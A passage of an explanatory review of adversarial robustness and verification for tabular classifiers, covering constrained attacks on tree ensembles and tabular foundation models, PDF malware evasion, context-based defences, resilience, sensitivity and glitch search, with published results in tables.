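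Their defence is a form of adversarial training that needs the model's gradient, so it applies to neural networks and not to trees. On home-loan data, training against a fixed budget sometimes increased the attacker's average profit, because it gave every application the same protection regardless of what an attacker could earn from it. Training with a separate budget for each record worked better against attackers who wanted a profit.

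Kireev and colleagues also compared their defence with hiding the columns that an attacker can change, which any developer can do, including one who uses trees. On the Twitter data, this lowered standard accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3% and left the attacker with nothing to change, so they didn't test their defence there. Standard accuracy fell further on the fraud data, from 75.5% to 68.5%, and on the home loans, from 68.0% to 55.6%. Robust training is worthwhile only if it keeps more accuracy than hiding the columns does.

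### Records that have to make sense

Kireev and colleagues chose columns that the attacker could change independently, which avoids records like the loan with an impossible monthly payment. Other attacks handle the links between columns directly. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) describes two.

CaFA, by Ben-Tov and colleagues, first searches for a small change that makes the model misclassify a record. It then adjusts the record to satisfy rules that forbid certain combinations of values, such as a positive balance with no open accounts. A program infers these rules from the data. CaFA produced valid adversarial examples more often than earlier attacks did, with fewer and smaller changes, but it attacked only neural networks. It also can't handle data with very many rules.

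The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA), by Simonetto and colleagues, starts from hand-written rules and combines two searches. The first follows the model's gradient, subtracts a penalty for every broken rule and repairs the record after each step. If that fails, CAA runs a genetic algorithm to lower the model's confidence in the correct class while keeping the change small and breaking as few rules as possible. Only the genetic algorithm works on trees.

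The same group's TabularBench, a benchmark from 2024, provides datasets with such rules and a collection of trained models. Its tests found all the neural networks for tabular data vulnerable to CAA. Djilani and colleagues used three of its datasets and included two tree ensembles. The credit data has 28 features and 9 rules, the phishing data 63 features and 14 rules, and the intensive-care data 186 features and 31 rules. The table shows the share of positive examples that each model classified correctly before and after the attack, with a distance budget of 0.5:

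| Model | Credit | Phishing links | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 64.6% → 27.5% | 95.9% → 48.3% | 49.3% → 11.0% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% → 10.3% | 97.4% → 16.3% | 80.4% → 35.7% |
| STG, a neural network | 66.0% → 52.6% | 93.3% → 56.9% | 77.6% → 63.6% |

Both tree ensembles lost more than STG on every dataset, although some other neural networks did worse than the trees. These figures cover only the positive class, so a model that called every example positive would score 100% throughout.

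The forest's results on the credit data also overstate its robustness. When Djilani and colleagues tested the forest on adversarial examples made for VIME, another neural network, it classified only 6.5% correctly, compared with 27.5% of those made for the forest itself. Both sets came from the same attack method, with the same budget and rules, so the genetic algorithm must have missed many changes that fool the forest. An exact search would show how many, but the MILP would first need the dataset's rules as extra constraints. Linear rules are simple to add, but the credit data has non-linear rules, which are harder.

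### Changing the file instead of the row

A loan application is nearly identical to its row in the table, because the applicant fills in many of the values herself, but a malware detector's row is a summary of a file. An attacker who finds a row that the detector accepts must still produce a working file with those features, and such a file may not exist. For this reason, Biggio and colleagues let their attacker only add keywords to a PDF.

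Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, avoided this difficulty by altering the PDF files themselves. Their program made random edits to a malicious file, ran each version in an isolated environment to check that it still did harm, and used the detector's score to choose which versions to edit further. Against each of two detectors, a random forest and an SVM with an RBF kernel, it turned all 500 malicious files it started with into versions that still did harm but went undetected.

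Tests on rows alone can underestimate a model's robustness if no real file has the features that fooled it, or overestimate it because a single edit to a file can change many features by large amounts. Yizheng Chen and colleagues mention a detector for websites that secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. One of its features records whether the page calls a particular mining function. Removing the function would stop the mining, so the feature appears very hard for an attacker to change. But if the detector checks for the function by name, the attacker can call it by another name. The feature then changes from 1 to 0, the largest change possible, and the page still works.

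A robustness proof for rows also holds for files if the permitted changes include every row the attacker could produce. This is hard to guarantee for malware but more feasible for a form with a few fields. Djilani and colleagues consider their attacks realistic because numbers directly describe the objects in their datasets, and they warn that results for malware could be worse.

### Models that classify from examples in their input

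A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on a huge collection of artificial tables. To classify a new row, the user gives the network that row and some labelled examples from the same dataset, which are called the context. The network then predicts the row's label without further training. TabPFN and TabICL are the best-known models of this kind, and they are often about as accurate as boosted trees.

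In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found that the second version of TabPFN behaves much like a nearest-neighbour classifier with a learned measure of similarity. A weighted vote of the context examples closely matched its predictions, and a handful of examples usually had most of the weight. The second version of TabICL behaves as if it compared the new row with an average for each class. Biloš and colleagues then designed attacks on these mechanisms, such as flipping the labels of the most influential context examples or distorting the distances between feature values. The attacks reduced accuracy, but they alter the context or transform the data as a whole, so they are weak evidence about the effect of small changes to a test row.

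Djilani and colleagues did test changes to individual rows, using CAA with the same budget and rules as for the trees. The accuracy of TabPFN's second version fell from 59.7% to 9.0% on the credit data, from 97.1% to 25.2% on the phishing links and from 70.7% to 30.8% on the intensive-care data. That makes it roughly as fragile as XGBoost, and the results for TabICL were similar. Running the genetic algorithm for 200 rounds instead of 50 cut both models' accuracy on the phishing links by more than half, so even the lower figures above may be too high.

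Adversarial examples also transferred between TabPFN and tree ensembles, though how well they did so varied greatly:

| Made for | Tested on | Credit | Phishing links | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | Random forest | 64.6% → 30.8% | 95.9% → 82.2% | 49.3% → 29.0% |
| TabPFN | XGBoost | 67.9% → 32.7% | 97.4% → 53.1% | 80.4% → 57.3% |
| Random forest | TabPFN | 59.6% → 34.6% | 97.0% → 72.3% | 70.5% → 62.4% |
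| XGBoost | TabPFN | 59.6% → 28.8% | 97.0% → 62.5% | 70.5% → 50.4% |

On the credit and intensive-care data, adversarial examples made for TabPFN harmed the random forest more than those made for XGBoost did. An attacker can also easily turn a foundation model such as TabPFN into a substitute for the target, just by giving it some labelled rows.

A foundation model is harder to attack when the attacker doesn't know its exact context. On the credit data, an attacker who knew TabPFN's exact context reduced its accuracy to 9.2%. An attacker with a different sample from the same data reduced it to 32.6%, and one with a tenth of the context reduced it to 46.0%.

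Djilani and colleagues also used the context to defend these models. They repeatedly replaced context examples with adversarial versions that kept their correct labels, and left the network unchanged. TabPFN's accuracy under CAA rose from 9.0% to 41.2% on the credit data, from 25.2% to 69.4% on the phishing links and from 30.8% to 51.5% on the intensive-care data, while its accuracy on unaltered positive examples changed by less than a percentage point. Adjusting the network's weights, as in ordinary adversarial training, helped much less. Djilani and colleagues compared the defended models with robustly trained neural networks, some of which did better, but not with robustly trained trees.

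## Does robustness at test points describe the whole model?

Adversarial accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly both as they are and under every change within ε, so it depends on which inputs are in the test set. If 800 of 1,000 randomly drawn inputs pass, adversarial accuracy is 80%, but the share among all inputs from the same source could easily be anywhere from 77.5% to 82.5%. A larger test set narrows that range but still provides little information about inputs that the source rarely produces, and an attacker may start from one of those.

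Robustness at one given input is a local property. A global property concerns every possible input, whether or not anyone has collected it. If the inputs vary continuously, no classifier that gives two different answers can have the global property of being ε-robust at every input. If we move in a straight line from an input the classifier accepts to one it rejects, in steps smaller than ε, the answer must change during some step. The two ends of that step are less than ε apart, so the classifier isn't ε-robust at either end. This argument holds for any ε above zero and any kind of classifier.

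One solution is to have the classifier withhold its answer near its boundary. Leino and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to do this. They call a classifier globally robust if, for any two inputs within ε of each other, it gives both the same answer or flags at least one as unreliable. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Robustness*, point out that we can convert any existing model by keeping its answers only where we can prove that no permitted change alters them. But doing this to an ordinary five-level decision tree trained on the cod-rna data would reduce the share of test inputs answered correctly from 87.4% to 43.3%, even though the attacker could change only one feature, by at most 0.07.

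### Resilience

Calzavara and colleagues mainly propose a weaker property that existing models can have without refusing to answer. A classifier is resilient at a test input if it is robust there and no permitted attack changes its answer at any other input in a small neighbourhood. The neighbourhood represents inputs that we might have drawn instead. These inputs need no labels, since the definition requires only that the answers stay the same.

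Suppose a tree first tests whether $x_1 \le 10$. If this is true, the tree predicts positive when $x_2 \le 5$; if it is false, the tree predicts positive when $x_2 \le 8$. The attacker can change one feature by up to 1. The tree is robust at (8.9, 7), because $x_1$ would have to rise by more than 1.1 to change the prediction. But an attack succeeds at (9.1, 7), so the tree isn't resilient at (8.9, 7) if the neighbourhood extends 0.2 in each direction and therefore includes (9.1, 7).

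The algorithm finds all the vulnerable inputs by sending the whole input space down the tree. At each leaf, it records which inputs arrive unchanged and which can arrive only after an attack. An input is vulnerable if an attack can move it to a leaf with a different answer. In this tree, the vulnerable inputs form strips along the thresholds, including one where $x_1$ is between 9 and 11 and $x_2$ is between 5 and 8. A test input is resilient if the tree classifies it correctly and its neighbourhood doesn't touch any of these strips.

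For an ensemble, the algorithm starts with the strips of the individual trees, because the majority vote can't change unless at least one tree's vote changes. It discards any strip where the majority stays the same and splits any it can't decide into smaller boxes. If it has to stop early, it treats the remaining boxes as vulnerable, so the result is a lower bound on resilience.

These are results for three pairs of models. The robust ones were trained with Treant, the attacker can change one feature, and the neighbourhood extends 0.05 in each direction for breast cancer and 0.01 for the others:

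| Model | Standard accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Resilience (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, 7 ordinary trees | 71.4% | 64.9% | 62.3% |
| Diabetes, 7 robust trees | 72.7% | 71.4% | 66.2% |
| Cod-rna, one ordinary tree | 87.4% | 43.3% | 33.0% |
| Cod-rna, one robust tree | 81.0% | 70.3% | 64.1% |
| Breast cancer, one ordinary tree | 95.6% | 91.1% | 87.4% |
| Breast cancer, one robust tree | 95.6% | 94.1% | 79.3% |

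On the breast cancer data, the robust tree has higher adversarial accuracy but lower resilience. Calzavara and colleagues also moved every test input at random within its neighbourhood 100 times and looked for positions where the tree failed. Only 79.3% of the inputs had no such position, which matches the lower bound on resilience, so the low result isn't caused by a loose bound. The tree is probably less resilient because training against changes of up to 0.15 doesn't favour thresholds further than that from the data.

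Adversarial accuracy varied under the same random moves. When the diabetes inputs moved by up to 0.04, it ranged from 63.0% to 70.1% for the ordinary ensemble and from 67.5% to 73.4% for the robust one. Calzavara and colleagues conclude that a lucky test set can give a false sense of security. But this test set has only about 150 inputs, and accuracy would vary by a similar amount between random samples of that size. A larger test set is a simpler remedy for that problem than a new property.

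Resilience also describes the model only near the test inputs. If the attacker can change every feature by up to $\varepsilon$ in L∞, and the neighbourhood extends a distance $\eta$ in each direction, then resilience is the same as ordinary robustness to changes of up to $\varepsilon + \eta$ in each feature, because the attacks on all the neighbouring inputs together cover exactly that larger box. In the experiments the attacker could change only one feature, so the two distances don't simply add up, but the check is still local.

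Finding the vulnerable strips took less than a second for a single tree, seconds for nine trees and about 16 minutes for 17 trees, using 20 processor threads. We can reuse the result for any test set. But most deployed ensembles have hundreds of trees, and for those an ordinary local verifier with a larger budget would be more practical.

### Sensitivity to chosen features

A lender may want to know whether an applicant's age can ever decide the outcome. Changing the ages of a few test applicants could easily miss the cases where it does. Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, search the whole input space instead. They call a model sensitive to a set of features if two inputs can differ only in those features, by any amount, and get different answers.

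By this definition, a model is sensitive to every feature that ever affects its answer, including income in a sensible loan model. The test is therefore useful mainly for features that shouldn't matter. Ahmad and colleagues make it more selective by also considering the model's confidence, which they calculate from the score $s$ as

$$\sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}} .$$

They require a confidence of at least $0.5 + p$ for one input and at most $0.5 - p$ for the other. In their example, two trees with three features decide whether to recommend a television programme:

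| Input | Score | Confidence in "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 2, 14) | −1.1 | 25% |
| (6, 2, 17) | 0.7 | 67% |
| (6, 4, 14) | 10.1 | Over 99.9% |
| (8, 4, 14) | −9.9 | Under 0.1% |

The first two inputs differ only in the third feature, and the last two differ only in the first. The model gives opposite answers within each pair, but with $p = 0.4$ only the last pair counts. That pair is more worrying because a small change turns a near-certain "yes" into a near-certain "no".

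Checking whether changing chosen features can change the answer is easy for a single tree. For ensembles it is NP-hard, even when only one feature can change and no tree has more than three levels. Ahmad and colleagues needed a new proof because the hardness result for robustness doesn't easily extend to a single chosen feature. They start from a 3-SAT problem, add the condition that a new variable $z$ is true, and turn all the conditions into an ensemble. The score is positive only if every condition holds, so changing $z$ can change the answer exactly when the original problem has a solution.

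*Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding out whether a feature can ever change the decision is hard even for stumps, whose robustness in L∞ is easy to verify. A robustness check starts from a known input, but here we have to search for one. If age can move the score by at most 0.1, for example, we need values of the other features that leave the score within 0.1 of the boundary. This resembles choosing numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total, which is also known to be hard.

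In practice, solvers can still handle large models. Varshney and colleagues report results for ensembles of up to 800 trees with eight levels. Their method looks for pairs of inputs close to the training data, whereas earlier searches often found pairs far from it. Pairs close to the data are better evidence that the model would treat real people this way.

#### How much of the model is sensitive?

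A single pair doesn't show whether a problem is common. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts the regions where it occurs. An ensemble's thresholds divide the input space into regions with a constant score. A region is sensitive if changing only the chosen features, across at most $d$ thresholds, can lead to another region whose score differs by more than $G$. In a small example, two features with two thresholds each give nine regions. If only the first feature can change, $d = 1$ and $G = 80$, two regions are sensitive, with scores of 70 and −15. The definition requires only a large difference in score, so a region can be sensitive even if the answer never changes.

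Their program, XCount, processes each permitted change to the chosen features separately, so it can remove branches that can no longer matter. It then uses random sampling to estimate the total without counting a region twice. With the experiments' settings, the estimate had at least a 90% chance of being within 10% of the true count. XCount solved 1,552 of 3,194 test problems within 30 minutes each, more than twice as many as the next best method. The ensembles had 10 to 100 trees. XCount finished fewer than half of the problems with more than 400 thresholds.

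Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. Their count of sensitive regions isn't yet suitable for such a rule, because a tiny region with no applicants counts as much as a large one with thousands. A model could pass even if most applicants were in the 1% of regions that are sensitive.

The count of sensitive regions is more useful for comparing similar models. Naik and colleagues trained ensembles on the Adult income data with increasing penalties on leaf values, and divided the input space at the thresholds of all the models. The number of sensitive regions generally fell as the penalty rose, while accuracy stayed at about 86%.

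### Glitches

Resilience and sensitivity don't distinguish a sensible cut-off from an erratic one. Chandra and colleagues look instead for glitches, where the answer changes and then changes back as one feature rises. Write $x^-$, $x$ and $x^+$ for three inputs that differ only in feature $i$, in increasing order. The magnitude of a glitch is the smaller of the two jumps in the score, divided by the distance between the outer points:

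$$\frac{\min\bigl(|f(x)-f(x^-)|,\; |f(x)-f(x^+)|\bigr)}{x_i^+ - x_i^-} .$$

If the score can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, a glitch's magnitude is at most $L/2$, because the middle point is always within half the total distance of one of the outer points. Trees have no such limit, because their scores jump. A model whose score only rises, or only falls, with each feature has no glitches, however steeply the score changes.

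Three oncologists confirmed the breast-cancer glitch as an anomaly. The predicted likelihood of malignancy is 80% when the average number of concave points is 0.0507, 29% at 0.0526 and 71% at 0.0539. This shows that the model behaves strangely, but no real patient could have this record, because it gives the standard error of the cell radius as −0.6, and a standard error can't be negative.

#### The 258 violations

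To compare glitches with ordinary failures of robustness, Chandra and colleagues used a published model from Chen and colleagues, trained to be robust on the ijcnn1 data. It has 60 trees with up to eight levels, and 22 features. They sampled 2,200 test inputs and ran Chen and colleagues' verifier around each one with a budget of 0.004. It found 258 violations, meaning test inputs whose answer could change within that distance. They then checked the labels of the training examples within the same distance of each input:

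| Nearby training examples | Violations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Had different labels | 35 | 14% |
| All had the same label | 137 | 53% |
| Too few to judge | 86 | 33% |

In the first group, the true class may change nearby, so the model could be right to change its answer. Chandra and colleagues conclude that treating every robustness violation as an anomaly would raise many false alarms. For this model, though, most of the alarms look justified, because 137 of the 172 violations they could judge occurred where all the known labels agreed. Even where nearby labels differ, the model may change its answer in the wrong place.

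Robust training reduced the number of robustness violations from 396 to 258, but a search around the same test inputs found 34 glitches in the robustly trained model, compared with 31 in the ordinary version.

The proportions were very different for other models. For the robust diabetes model, 389 of 392 violations had different labels nearby, compared with none of 461 for the robust web spam model. The size of the neighbourhood affects this comparison. For the robust breast cancer model it was 0.278, which makes it easy to find examples of both classes.

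Some of these counts are also hard to reconcile with earlier measurements. The ordinary web spam model had only 125 violations within 0.004, although the sampling rule implies 9,900 test inputs and Chen and colleagues found an average $r^*$ of 0.00076 for such a model. For the two handwritten-digit models, the study reports 3,125 violations with different labels within 0.004, but Yang and colleagues found that images of different digits are at least 0.737 apart. The study may have measured distance or sampled inputs differently for these models, so the ijcnn1 result shouldn't be combined with theirs into an overall rate.

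#### Finding the largest glitch

Deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch above a given magnitude is NP-complete, even for trees with four levels. The proof again starts from a 3-SAT problem. It gives each condition two copies of the same small tree, one active only when a new feature is low and the other only when it is high. As the new feature increases, the total score drops to zero and then rises again. The drop is large enough to count as such a glitch only if a single input can satisfy every condition.

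The search program, Vikriti, uses the MILP that Kantchelian and colleagues designed for finding adversarial examples. Vikriti makes three copies of the variables, one for each point of the glitch, and requires all features except one to be equal across the copies. It doesn't need a starting input, so it searches the entire input space.

Chandra and colleagues tested 15 models and found glitches in all of them. The largest had 1,000 trees with up to five levels, and the deepest had eight levels but at most 302 trees. Finding the largest glitch took about 0.01 seconds for a breast cancer model with four trees and about an hour for a heart disease model with 700. For five models, including both models with 1,000 trees, the solver reached its limit of 5,000 seconds and returned the best glitch it had found.

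Such a result can be far from the maximum. For the model that the oncologists' example came from, the solver had reached a magnitude of only 0.1 when time ran out. The example has a magnitude of about 130 in the feature's own units, and of at least 0.4 when the feature is rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

The finding that every model has glitches is also weaker than it sounds. The global search accepted any magnitude above 0.001, with features scaled from 0 to 1. At that threshold, the three points can lie at the two ends and the middle of a feature's range, provided the answer changes and changes back, which happens in many real relationships. The local search is more informative for finding faults because it keeps the points close together.

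### Do these properties predict mistakes?

The studies of resilience, sensitive regions and glitches didn't collect newly labelled inputs to check whether the models made more mistakes where these properties failed. The 137 violations surrounded by matching labels are the most direct evidence of such mistakes, because the model gives two different answers where one is probably wrong. But these are failures of ordinary local robustness, which doesn't depend on the newer definitions.

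The results for sensitive regions support the opposite conclusion. On the Adult data, stronger penalties removed many of these regions without making the models noticeably more accurate. Perhaps the changes in score there were correct, or perhaps hardly any test inputs were in those regions.

Chandra and colleagues suspect that most glitches occur where training data is scarce, though they haven't tested this. If they are right, ordinary test sets will also contain few inputs from those regions, so a glitch could be a real mistake without affecting the measured error rate. A useful next experiment would be to search only among records that could exist, then ask experts to label inputs inside and just outside the glitches.
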